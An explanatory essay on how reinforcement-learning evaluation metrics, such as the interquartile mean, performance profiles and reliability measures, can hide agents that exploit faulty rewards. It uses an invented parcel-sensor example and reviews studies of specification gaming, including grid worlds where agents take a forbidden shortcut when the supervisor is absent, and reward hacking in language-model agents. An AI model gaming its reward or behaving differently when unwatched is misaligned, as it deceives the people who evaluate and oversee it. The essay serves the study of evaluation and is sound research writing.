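IQM = (2/K) · (x₍K/4+1₎ + … + x₍3K/4₎).

Agarwal and colleagues presented the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. A few outlier tasks can dominate the mean, while the median stays the same even if nearly half the tasks score zero. The IQM is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median, so its intervals are narrower. It is also much less biased than the median. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median changed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while the expected IQM changed by 0.006.

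The choice of aggregate can decide which algorithm ranks higher. In the results of Hafner and colleagues, the algorithm Rainbow scores higher than the algorithm IQN on both the median (1.47 to 1.29) and the mean (9.12 to 8.85) when the reference is a human gamer. When the reference is human world records, IQN has the higher mean (0.21 to 0.17).

The original argument was mainly about outlier tasks, but later papers also apply it to outlier runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* uses the IQM because a few Atari runs with unusually high scores can make the mean overstate the agent's "typical performance".

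In the parcel task, the IQM drops the five lowest returns (81 to 93) and the five highest (111, 114, 119, 193 and 207). The remaining ten average 101.6, for a normalised score of about 1.02. This excludes both exploits, so the score would be the same if waving a parcel scored 2,000 points instead of 200. The bootstrap interval is less than half as wide as the mean's. For someone who wants to know how well the robot usually delivers parcels, 1.02 is a better answer than the mean's 1.10 because it leaves out the runs that a person checking for exploits would need to see.

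Trimming can also remove an entire task. Suppose a benchmark has 26 tasks with ten runs each, and the agent finds an exploit in every run of one task. Those ten scores are 3.8% of the 260 pooled scores. The IQM drops the top 65, so it drops all ten if the exploit scores higher than honest play on the other tasks. Even with six such tasks, all 60 exploit scores would fall in the top quarter and be dropped.

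The mean, by contrast, would be 2.9 if the exploited task scored 50 and the other 25 scored 1. Anyone who wondered why it was so high would soon trace it to that task and have a reason to examine it, though they might find a weak reference player, as on James Bond, rather than an exploit.

The IQM does not discard every score produced by an exploit. If an exploit raises the score on a difficult game from 0.2 to 0.6, the new score could fall in the middle half of the pool and count as ordinary progress.

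*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* warns against using the IQM on a single task. It gives examples from deep Q-learning (DQN), where some agents in Lunar Lander flew off into space and a few in Cliff World learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. It argues that dropping these runs means ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings. It adds that the designers of the IQM had collections of tasks in mind, where a few trivial or nearly impossible games can distort an average. The warning is about bad runs, but the IQM also removes unusually good ones.

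### Profiles, gaps and the probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues did not expect one average to be enough. They also recommended a performance profile, a curve that shows what fraction of runs score above each possible threshold τ:

F(τ) = (1/M) Σₘ (number of runs on task m with a score above τ) / N.

The profile for the parcel task alone starts at 1 and falls steeply between τ = 0.81 and τ = 1.19, where the runs that delivered the parcel scored. It then stays flat at 0.10 until τ = 1.93 and drops to zero at 2.07. The flat stretch shows that a tenth of the runs scored far above the rest. The profile keeps more information about an exploit than any other recommended tool.

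Researchers usually draw one profile for the whole benchmark. If the parcel task is one of 26 tasks with 20 runs each, the two exploits are 2 of 520 scores and raise the curve by 0.4 percentage points. Other tasks may also have scores near 2, and the pooled curve does not show which task a score came from. Agarwal and colleagues count the profile's insensitivity to extreme runs as a strength, because a single run can move the profile by at most 1/(MN) at any threshold.

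The study also looks at games separately in an appendix, which plots 100 DER scores for each of the 26 games. Most of the distributions were skewed, heavy-tailed or multimodal, and the one for the game Hero had several peaks. The plots show how many agents scored in each peak, but not how those agents played. The study's public data are also scores. Omi and colleagues went further and released every policy they trained, so other researchers can watch the agents behind an odd score.

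The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

gap = (1/MN) Σ max(0, γ − x).

The optimality gap suits cases where reaching human level matters and exceeding it does not. Every score above the target counts as zero shortfall, so scores of 1.01 and 2.07 are equivalent. An algorithm that found the sensor exploit in every run would have a gap of zero, the best possible value, without delivering a parcel. Hafner and colleagues recommended a closely related measure the year before. They divide each score by the human world record, cap the result at 1 and take the mean. If both measures use the same reference score, that mean is 1 minus the optimality gap.

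The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of algorithm X beats a run of algorithm Y on a randomly chosen task. For one task, the researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y:

P(X > Y) = (wins + ½ · ties) / (number of pairs).

The final figure is the average over tasks. Only the order of the scores matters, so a win by one point counts as much as a win by a thousand. Agarwal and colleagues applied the measure to published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, and found that several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding in a random comparison.

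The table applies these measures to the 20 parcel runs, and to the 18 that remain without the exploits.

| Measure | All 20 runs | 18 delivering runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.015 | 1.00 |
| IQM | 1.016 | 1.00 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| Probability of improvement over the 18 delivering runs | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Share of runs above 1.5 (one point on the profile) | 0.10 | 0 |

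Every performance measure improves slightly when the exploits are included. The differences in the median, the IQM and the gap are small enough to have come from a few ordinary runs. A reader could notice something unusual only in the last row, and only if they have the profile for this task and check it above 1.5.

### Reliability, measured from below

The measures so far summarise how well an algorithm performs. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures of how consistently it performs. They cover variation over time within a run, between runs, and between repeated trials of one trained policy. For each kind of variation, there is a measure of dispersion (the width of the distribution) and a measure of risk.

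Chan and colleagues measured dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They preferred it to the standard deviation because scores during training are often far from normally distributed, with one cluster near the starting level and another near the final level. In the parcel task, removing the exploits lowers the interquartile range from 15 points to 13 and the standard deviation from 32 to 10, so the standard deviation is much more sensitive to them.

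Risk is the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the value that a fraction α of the scores fall below. Between runs, this is the average score of the worst runs. With α = 0.1, the worst two parcel runs scored 81 and 86, so the risk measure is 83.5, whether or not the data include the exploits. The same calculation at the other end of the distribution would give 200, the average of the two exploits, but Chan and colleagues examine only the lower tail. Their concern was that an unreliable algorithm could be costly or dangerous, and they took low scores as the sign of danger.

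The measures of change over time work the same way. One risk measure takes the largest drops in performance between successive evaluations, and another takes the largest falls from an earlier peak. If an agent discovers the exploit partway through training, its return may jump from 100 to 200, but neither measure registers a rise. The corresponding dispersion measure takes the interquartile range of the changes within a sliding window, which usually excludes a single large jump.

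The lower tail can still contain unintended strategies. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes a Bank Heist agent that collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out and ended with a poor score. It reports similar loops in Kangaroo, Krull and two other games. If only some runs fell into such a loop, their low scores could show up in the risk measure. Most games had only one training run, so the results give little evidence of how often this happens.

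The reliability measures added information for their intended purpose. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several MuJoCo tasks. Two of them, SAC and TD3, had similar median performance, but SAC did better on every measure of reliability during training. To combine results across tasks, Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. This avoids mixing reward scales but discards the size of the differences between algorithms.

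### Intervals that shrink and intervals that do not

Plots of confidence intervals and plots of spread often look alike, with a shaded band around a line, but they answer different questions. A confidence interval for the mean of n runs has the form

mean ± t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation across runs and t is a multiplier close to 2 for large n. As n grows, the interval shrinks towards zero width. With the 20 parcel runs it is the mean plus or minus 15 points. With 2,000 runs it would be about plus or minus 1.4, although a tenth of the robots would still be waving parcels at the sensor. The standard deviation would stay near 32. Chan and colleagues rejected confidence intervals as a measure of dispersion for this reason, and Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to the now popular intervals for the IQM.

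*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals for showing spread. An (α, β) tolerance interval should contain the central fraction β of all future runs, with an error rate of α. The researcher takes the percentiles that enclose the central β of the observed runs, then widens that range to allow for the small sample, using the binomial distribution to calculate how much widening the number of runs requires. With more runs, the interval approaches the true percentiles and stops shrinking.

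The guide's example is DQN on Mountain Car. In this task, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley and normally loses a point for every step. The guide plots 50 runs with a tolerance interval for β = 0.9. The average learning curve matches none of the 50 agents, so the guide suggests also plotting the agent with the median performance, whose curve is much more erratic.

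In a larger sample of 1,000 agents, the average can mislead because the distribution of final returns has two peaks. An agent will most likely score about −450, and some score about −250, but the mean is about −425. If every agent scored exactly −450 or −250, a mean of −425 would imply that about one in eight scored −250, which is close to the share of exploits in the parcel task. The guide uses the two peaks to argue for reporting more than a mean, but it does not describe how the driving differed between them.

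For the 20 parcel runs, a tolerance interval with α = 0.05 and β = 0.9 covers the entire observed range, from 81 to 207. Even that is too narrow to guarantee the stated error rate, which takes at least 46 runs without assumptions about the distribution's shape. But a reader could at least see from the upper end, 207, that some run doubled the expected return.

Whether this holds with more runs depends on β. With very many runs, the interval for β = 0.9 would settle at about 84 to 200, because it leaves out only the top 5% of runs and the exploit occurs in 10%. The guide also shows intervals for β = 0.7, which leave out the top 15%. For the parcel task, that interval would settle at about 90 to 116, and the exploit would no longer appear in the plot. The wider interval would also leave out an exploit found in fewer than 5% of runs.

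Even the interval from 84 to 200 would look the same if the returns were spread evenly between its ends. A reader needs the individual returns, or a profile for that one task, to see that no run scored between 119 and 193.

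## Studies that looked at what agents did

Researchers knew that even a complete list of returns doesn't show how the agents earned them. Several papers on reproducibility describe odd behaviour or link to videos of it, and a few separate projects built tools for studying behaviour directly. But very few studies sorted every run by what the agent did. This is necessary to find out how common a strategy is, whereas describing one takes only a single run.

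### The swimmer that does not swim

Henderson and colleagues used the Swimmer agent from the first section, which curls up and flails for a return of about 130, to warn that learning curves can mislead. The agent's curve can rise and level off as if training had succeeded, although the agent never learns to swim. The researchers saw the problem in video replays and concluded that papers should show "demonstrations of the learned policy in action" as well as returns.

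"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" reports that Swimmer agents could curl up and flail instead of swimming, for a return of about 130, but not how many runs did this or under which algorithms. The paper compares four algorithms on Swimmer, with five runs each. The average return was 31 for DDPG, 50 for ACKTR (a relative of TRPO), 107 for PPO and 214 for TRPO, with a bootstrap interval for TRPO from 141 to 287. TRPO's average could come from three runs at 130 and two at 340, or from five runs spread evenly from about 100 to 330. In the first case, most runs of the best-scoring algorithm would have been flailing.

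The same paper describes a second local optimum, on Hopper. Hopper's survival bonus lets an agent earn about 1,000 points just by staying upright for 1,000 steps. Henderson and colleagues write that DDPG does this, and cite its learning curve as evidence. But the five DDPG runs averaged 1,632 points, so at least one must have done more than stay upright, though the description may fit some of the others.

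The paper's closing recommendations omit the request for demonstrations, so a researcher could follow them all and still publish a flailing swimmer as a success. The recommendations are to match the published performance of baseline algorithms, run many trials with different seeds, test differences for significance, and report every setting, implementation detail and evaluation method. The conclusion does suggest demonstrating "areas of application", but this means showing where an algorithm would be useful, not filming its policies.

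### A hundred seeds and several gaits

Mania, Guy and Recht, in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, had enough runs to count strategies. Their policy is a single matrix M that converts the robot's observations into joint torques. At each iteration, the algorithm draws random matrices δₖ, tries the policies M + νδₖ and M − νδₖ for one episode each, and moves M towards the ones that scored better:

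M ← M + (α / bσ) Σₖ [r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ)] δₖ.

Here r is the return of an episode, ν the size of the trial changes, α the step size, b the number of directions used and σ the standard deviation of the returns collected for that update. Behaviour affects the update only through r, so the update does not favour one gait over another that earns the same return.

The method takes little compute. In the preprint *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), the median time to reach 6,000 points on Humanoid was 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors. This made it practical to train 100 seeds on each of six MuJoCo tasks. Training succeeded on about 70% of seeds, except on Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where it succeeded on 20%.

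Mania and colleagues attributed the failures to some seeds needing more iterations and others leading to local optima. On Humanoid, they saw robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion, all on seeds where training was slow. They argued that researchers should use many seeds to determine how often an algorithm finds local optima, and they wrote in their introduction that they measure how often their own method finds suboptimal gaits.

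However, the figure for the 100 seeds shows percentiles of reward. For Humanoid, it separates the lowest 30% of returns, the middle 40% and the highest 30%. Neither the figure nor the preprint's appendices, which cover the calculation of maximum rewards and the settings tried, includes a count of gaits, such as how many robots hopped or walked backwards. The closest available number is Recht's statement that almost a quarter of seeds produced peculiar gaits.

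Reward percentiles are a poor substitute for counting odd gaits. Recht's four Humanoid gaits all passed the success threshold, so an odd gait need not be in the lowest group, and a robot in that group may be walking normally but still learning. Labeling the gait from each of 100 seeds would have been enough for a useful estimate. For example, 25 odd gaits would put the true frequency between about 17% and 35%.

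Looking at behaviour helped Mania and colleagues improve how they measured success. In the Humanoid task, the robot earns a survival bonus of 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, or slightly more than 5,000 if the robot falls forward at the end. Earlier papers had set the threshold for success at 2,500 or 5,280 points. Mania and colleagues judged these thresholds meaningless for a walking task and used 6,000. Their own algorithm had also learned to stand still on tasks with a survival bonus, so they removed the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation.

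In their Swimmer results, TRPO's success depends on the threshold. One comparison in the preprint requires a return of 325, which TRPO never reached. Another, with a related method called Evolution Strategies, requires only 128.25, which TRPO did reach. But an agent can earn almost exactly 128.25 by curling up and flailing, so reaching that threshold is no evidence of swimming.

The preprint also warns that one algorithm may beat another in simulation by exploiting the simulator's quirks. More seeds would make such a result more reliable, but the advantage would still come from those quirks.

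### Equal returns from different gaits

Five years later, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that some gaits with the same average return differ in how easily a small change to the network's weights disrupts them. They saved a policy during training, applied one more training update and measured the new policy's return. They repeated this 1,000 times from the same saved policy and, because each update used a random batch of data, obtained a distribution of returns. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so the spread came entirely from small differences in the weights.

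They published videos of pairs of policies with similar means and very different spreads. Three of the pairs are:

| Task and algorithm | Mean return after one update | Standard deviation | Gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 5,152 | 442 | Stays close to the ground |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 5,142 | 2,042 | Often tips up into the air, eventually falls |
| Hopper, SAC | 1,713 | 117 | Upright and balanced |
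| Hopper, SAC | 1,721 | 820 | Curved and unstable, eventually trips |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 2,241 | 94 | More upright |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 2,229 | 922 | Leans backwards, falls near the end |

The standard deviation in each row measures variation among 1,000 policies, each a single update away from the same saved policy, not variation between seeds. The figure of 2,042 therefore doesn't show how often a new training run would produce the risky HalfCheetah gait, but it suggests that the final score of a run with such a gait depends partly on the exact update at which training stops.

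To find out where the low returns came from, Rahn and colleagues compared successful and failing episodes from the same neighbourhood. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. Walker2d then fell and the episode ended, while HalfCheetah got stuck and earned little, though it sometimes recovered. They summarised the risk with a left-tail probability,

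LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ · mode(Y)),

where Y is the return after one update and the mode is its most common value. For some policies, roughly one update in ten cut the return by at least half.

The study covered 600 policies, from three algorithms with 20 seeds each and ten checkpoints per seed. Rahn and colleagues plotted the mean and spread for all of them, but they illustrated the gaits with selected examples and did not sort the full set by gait.

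Their measure also detects fragile behaviour rather than unintended behaviour. A parcel robot that stands still and waves a parcel at the sensor might keep scoring about 200 after almost any small update. Its policy would look excellent, with a high mean and a low spread.

Rahn and colleagues mixed the weights of two policies in varying proportions, θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, and measured the return of each mixture. On each task, they tested 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs. The return rarely collapsed when both policies came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them, but it often did when they came from different runs. Rahn and colleagues suggested that each run may specialise in one family of behaviours. If so, a researcher could describe most runs with a single label.

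The evidence that the runs learned different things is indirect. Reordering the hidden units of a neural network changes the position of its weights without changing what it does. Two runs could therefore learn the same gait with differently arranged networks, and mixing their weights would still produce a network that fails. Someone would have to watch the robots to find out whether they moved differently.

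### A second score, hidden from the agent

By the time Henderson and colleagues published their warning, another group was building tasks in which a computer could score behaviour separately from reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of grid worlds, each at most ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Every world has a reward function R, which is used to train the agent, and a performance function R*, which measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted and which the agent never observes. The two functions differ in what the paper calls specification problems.

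In four of these worlds, both of the algorithms they tested, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn high reward while scoring poorly on the hidden function:

| World | What earns reward | What the hidden score measures | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Entering arrow tiles in the clockwise direction | Net clockwise progress around the track | To move back and forth without completing the race |
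| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | To put a bucket over their heads, which makes every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | Reaching a goal quickly | The same, minus a penalty for pushing a box where it cannot be moved back | To push the box regardless |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal, with a penalty for a shortcut only if a supervisor is present | The same, with the penalty always applied | To take the shortcut when the supervisor is away |

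Strategies are hardest to tell apart by return in the boat race, where moving back and forth on one tile earns as much as driving laps. They are almost as hard to tell apart in the box world. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the box world, reports a return of 43 and a hidden score of 43 for the careful route, and a return of 45 and a hidden score of 35 for the careless one.

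In the parcel example, the hidden score could be a counter at the bottom of the chute. It would record about 100 parcels for a robot that delivers and none for a robot that waves. A researcher would also need the return, since an idle robot delivers nothing either. A high return with no deliveries would identify the exploit.

Leike and colleagues still reported averages. They trained each algorithm with 20 seeds, removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce variance, because A2C sometimes collapsed during training, and averaged the learning curves of the remaining 15. They described the exploits in words but did not report how many runs used each one. An average hidden score halfway between honest and dishonest play could mean that half the runs cheat, or that every run cheats half the time.

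Removing the worst runs can also make an exploit look more or less common, depending on which score defines "worst". Among the 20 parcel runs, the five with the lowest returns all come from robots that deliver, so removing them raises the exploit's share from 10% to 13%. Removing the five runs with the fewest parcels delivered would instead reduce the share to zero, because both runs that use the exploit are among them.

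A more basic limit of the approach is that the designer must know what to measure. Leike and colleagues tailored each hidden function to its own world, with the loophole already in mind, and cautioned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) still uses this design, giving language models text versions of the same worlds and reporting reward and performance separately.

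### Comparing runs by what they do

Atari games have no hidden score, so researchers who wanted to compare strategies had to watch the agents or find another way to measure their play. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) made watching easier by releasing trained agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three independent runs of each, along with recordings of their play. Its software arranges the videos in a grid, with one column for each algorithm and one row for each run.

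In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface occasionally for oxygen. Such and colleagues report that all three runs each of A2C, Evolution Strategies and a genetic algorithm converged on the same poor strategy of diving to the bottom and shooting fish until the oxygen ran out. Algorithms that learn to estimate the value of each action, such as Rainbow, used more sophisticated strategies.

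Three out of three is a weak estimate for any one algorithm, because at the 95% level it is compatible with a strategy that occurs in as few as 37% of runs. Still, it is an estimate of how often a strategy occurs, which the 100 Humanoid seeds did not provide.

Such and colleagues also looked for differences in behaviour automatically, by training an image classifier to identify which algorithm was playing from a single frame of a game. Across 13 games, its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. In Seaquest it often confused the three algorithms whose submarines ran out of oxygen, which is consistent with the videos. They tested the classifier on a fifth of the collected frames and do not mention keeping whole runs aside, so it may partly have recognised individual agents rather than behaviour typical of an algorithm.

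*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) studies individual agents. It groups similar game screens into discrete states and compares how agents play in the states they share. Its Atari test used seven games and 20 agents per game, from four algorithms with five seeds each. The task was to match a sample of play to the agent that had produced it. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same test and reports that the 2021 paper's main method of grouping screens gave the highest accuracy on most of the games.

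This is one of the few experiments that compare behaviour seed by seed, but it assumes that each of the 20 agents has its own style. Good accuracy shows that the agents can be told apart, but not how many strategies they use between them. In the parcel task, a sufficiently sensitive metric would separate the 18 robots that deliver into 18 styles, although counting exploits would require putting them all in one group.

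Another way to learn about a strategy is to change the game and see whether the agent can still play. Such and colleagues noted that this was difficult with the original Atari software, whose rules are written in an old assembly language, so they added noise to the images instead. *ToyBox* (2018) offered rewritten versions of popular Atari games that let researchers check an agent against specific requirements and analyse it during training. *Toybox* (2019) demonstrated the approach in four case studies.

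*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* applies the idea on a larger scale, with 32 variations of 17 games. The variations simplify the games, so an agent that had learned the intended skill should cope with them. Performance dropped on most of them, and the paper concludes that the agents had consistently learned shortcuts. Its interquartile means do not show whether all three agents for a game relied on the same shortcut.

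The same test would work on the parcel robot. If a researcher moved the sensor deep inside the chute, where the gripper cannot reach, robots that deliver would still score about 100 and robots that wave would score nothing. The researcher could then count how many robots used each strategy from returns alone, but would need to suspect the sensor already to think of moving it.

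## Why return remained the measure

By the end of 2018, researchers had filmed trained agents, described their gaits and built tasks with a hidden score for behaviour. Those studying reproducibility still measured runs by their returns and seldom said why they preferred returns to strategies, though they did explain related choices, such as averaging over seeds. Their explanations and practice suggest six possible reasons, some stated and others implied.

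### A comparison needs a number

Most of these papers were meant to help researchers decide which of two algorithms is better. Colas and colleagues say so in their 2019 guide, which defines its problem as a comparison of "Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2". This comparison requires results that can be ranked. A return of 130 is higher than a return of 110, but delivering parcels can't be ranked against waving one at a sensor until someone specifies the robot's purpose. The aim of ranking algorithms is stated, but it is an inference that this aim led researchers to pass over strategies.

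The alternative measures that two of the studies considered were also summaries of return. In a footnote, Colas and colleagues listed other criteria for comparing algorithms, such as lower variance, a high minimum and the area under the learning curve, but said they lacked the space to investigate them. Islam and colleagues gave the most explicit reason for choosing a measure. They considered the average return, the standard deviation of returns and two kinds of maximum. They described the maxima as "highly biased" and the other two as the most stable, and used the average for most of their comparisons. The choice affected the reported results. For TRPO on Hopper, their longest experiment gave an average return of 2,421 and a maximum average return of 3,476.

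The wish to rank algorithms explains why researchers wanted a number, but not why they chose return. They could have ranked algorithms by the share of runs that deliver parcels, for example. Colas and colleagues mention a set of simulated robot tasks that measure performance as a success rate between 0 and 1. Nagarajan and colleagues also measured scores, even though they were comparing sources of randomness within a single algorithm rather than ranking algorithms.

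### Success defined as expected return

A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning defines success as return. Henderson and colleagues open their paper by describing the field as the study of how an agent can learn a policy that "maximizes expected cumulative rewards". Colas and colleagues define an algorithm's performance as its average return over evaluation episodes, and Agarwal and colleagues note that the scores they analyse are often average undiscounted returns. The researchers state these definitions without arguing for them, so it is an inference, though a small one, that the definitions settled the choice of measure.

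The reward hypothesis underlies these definitions. It is the claim that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, put it forward in 2004. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call it a presupposition that frames the field, much as the Church–Turing thesis, a claim about what machines can compute, frames the study of computation.

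Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They start with an agent that has its own preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
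- The preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

The fifth axiom concerns time. If the same step t is added to the start of two histories, the preference between the longer histories must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between the originals, where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. When all five axioms hold, and only then, there is a reward r for each step such that the value u of a history is

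u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. Applying the formula repeatedly turns the value into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues then extend the result to the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning.

This result strongly supports using return as the measure. If a benchmark's reward accurately expresses the designer's preferences, two policies with the same expected return are equally good by the designer's standards, even if one robot hops and the other walks.

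However, the theorem proves only that a suitable reward exists, and a given benchmark may use a different one. When the preferences belong to a designer, the reward depends on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. In the parcel task, a suitable reward might count parcels at the bottom of the chute. The sensor at the mouth of the chute supplies a different reward, and the theorem does not show that returns measured with it matter.

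The hypothesis also doesn't fully match what researchers measured. Abel and colleagues point out that the axiom about mixtures excludes goals that are sensitive to risk, such as giving up some average return to avoid bad outcomes. Chan and colleagues nevertheless measured the average of an algorithm's worst runs, and Colas and colleagues listed low variance as a possible criterion. These researchers considered alternatives to expected return, but the alternatives were still functions of return.

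Abel and colleagues also suggest why alternatives to return were hard to find. Reinforcement learning has no standard mathematical model of an agent, although it has one of an environment, the Markov decision process, which specifies the states, the actions, their consequences and the rewards. They argue that the field's experimental work therefore lacks most concepts centred on the agent. If they are right, researchers had no shared way to describe strategies as they did for scores. However, their article is a position paper, not a survey of experiments, and its examples of missing concepts, such as embodiment and limited resources, are more abstract than a strategy such as a robot's gait.

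### Seeds treated as noise

Researchers said they wanted to remove the differences between seeds. Islam and colleagues advised future work to "attempt to negate the effect of random seeds" by averaging many runs. Colas and colleagues remarked that the seed is not a hyperparameter (a setting that a researcher may tune). This was good advice, because averaging over many seeds makes a lucky one much less useful.

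On this view, the return of run i is

Rᵢ = μ + εᵢ,

where μ is the algorithm's expected return and εᵢ is the luck of the seed. Averaging many runs makes the luck cancel out, and if εᵢ is only luck, nothing of interest disappears. But in the parcel task, run 7 scored 207 when μ was 110, and most of that difference of 97 points came from a different strategy. More runs would bring the average closer to 110, which is not the expected return of either strategy.

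Treating seeds as noise explains why studies averaged across runs better than it explains why they measured return. Islam and colleagues also asked researchers to publish the standard deviation, and later papers studied the variation itself. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks and published every return distribution. They argue that researchers overlook variation between runs because so many papers focus on improving aggregate performance over a baseline, but they too describe each run by its returns.

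### Scores can be pooled, but strategies are local

Agarwal and colleagues' method pools normalised scores from many tasks. Strategies are harder to combine, because one such as "waves a parcel at the sensor" does not apply to Breakout, and a benchmark of 50 games would need 50 lists of strategies. This disadvantage is an inference, since the papers do not discuss it.

Researchers may have kept measuring returns partly because labelling strategies takes so much work. Some found even reporting returns burdensome. Agarwal and colleagues say that tables with a mean for every task become overwhelming beyond a few tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood decided against drawing a separate performance profile for each algorithm and task because they would have had to inspect more than 100 plots, which they call laborious. Labelling the strategies behind each plot would take even longer.

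Researchers could still pool a broader category by judging whether each run did what the task's designers intended. Each task would then yield a share of successful runs between 0 and 1, with no need for a human reference score. Researchers would have to write a criterion for each task, as Leike and colleagues did for their grid worlds. The need to pool results also cannot explain why the earliest studies measured return, because Islam and colleagues used only two tasks and Nagarajan and colleagues used one.

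### Behaviour takes time to watch and judgement to label

A program that trains an agent already has the reward at every step, so recording the return takes almost no extra work. To record a strategy, somebody has to save the policy, record video of it in action, watch the video and decide what to call the behaviour. None of the main papers gives this as a reason for using returns, so this explanation is inferred too.

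Two people watching the same agent might disagree about how to label its strategy, but they would read the same return. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a collection of about 60 cases in which an agent met the literal terms of its objective but not the intended outcome. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the red block over instead. The discussion contrasts this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol, and which surprised human experts and proved pivotal. *Specification gaming* places undesirable and desirable surprises on one spectrum and says that there is no objective way to tell them apart.

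Viewing time was less of an obstacle. At one minute each, the 100 Humanoid robots that Mania and colleagues trained would have taken less than two hours to watch. Five runs on each of 50 Atari games produce 250 agents, and watching each for ten minutes would take about 42 hours. That is a week's work for one person, but little compared with the resources needed to train them. Henderson and colleagues did watch some of their agents, and Such and colleagues published recordings from 55 games.

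Researchers who can measure behaviour automatically may still not count strategies. Leike and colleagues used a program to score behaviour in their grid worlds, but averaged the scores over runs.

### Runs were expensive

Agarwal and colleagues say that five runs on each of 50 Atari games take 1,000 days of GPU time, or roughly four days per run, and that this is why most papers made so few runs. They date the habit of making five runs or fewer to the first work on deep Q-learning for Atari. They doubt that more computing power will end it, because researchers also move on to more demanding tasks such as the strategy game StarCraft.

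The computation required is therefore a stated reason for making few runs, while its connection to the choice of return is an inference. Five runs can contribute to a useful average over 50 games, but they give little evidence of how often a strategy occurs.

If scarcity had been the main obstacle, researchers with plenty of runs should have counted strategies. Four of the largest studies did not:

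| Study | Training runs | What it reports about strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues | 100 on each of 6 tasks | Descriptions of some odd gaits, no count |
| Colas and colleagues | 192 for each of 2 algorithms on one task | Nothing |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 100 for each of 5 algorithms on 26 games | Nothing |
| Tanaka and Mahmood | 100 for each of 2 algorithms on 59 tasks | Nothing |

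The third study alone involved 13,000 training runs. Its purpose was to find out what researchers can conclude from a few runs, which may be why it used all those runs only to study scores. Researchers may also have kept habits they formed when runs were scarce, but nobody has tested that.

### The case for return

There is a good argument that return was the right measure, even if researchers settled for it. Suppose two programs search for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The better program is the one that finds lower points, whether or not its answers look sensible. A reinforcement learning algorithm is also a search program, and the reward defines what it searches for. When every algorithm faces the same reward, return measures how well each one searched, without depending on anyone's taste.

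Krakovna and colleagues argue that when benchmarks such as Atari are used to develop algorithms, it is "unimportant in this context" whether an agent uses a loophole. They even call it a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the specified objective. An evaluation that penalised strange strategies might have penalised AlphaGo's Move 37. Similarly, the usual advice on designing rewards is to specify what the agent should achieve and let it discover how.

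If an agent exploits a faulty sensor, the fault is in the task, and the benchmark's designers should repair the sensor and run the comparison again. Penalising the algorithm that found the fault would favour algorithms that search less well.

### When the better algorithm delivers fewer parcels

Two invented algorithms show how far this argument reaches. On the parcel task, algorithm A finds the sensor exploit in 10% of its runs and algorithm B finds it in 30%. They are otherwise identical: runs that deliver parcels average 100 points, and runs that wave a parcel average 200. If q is the share of runs that exploit the sensor, the mean return is

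100 · (1 − q) + 200 · q = 100 + 100q.

This gives 110 for A and 130 for B, and the whole difference comes from q. The table shows the value each measure would approach with unlimited runs.

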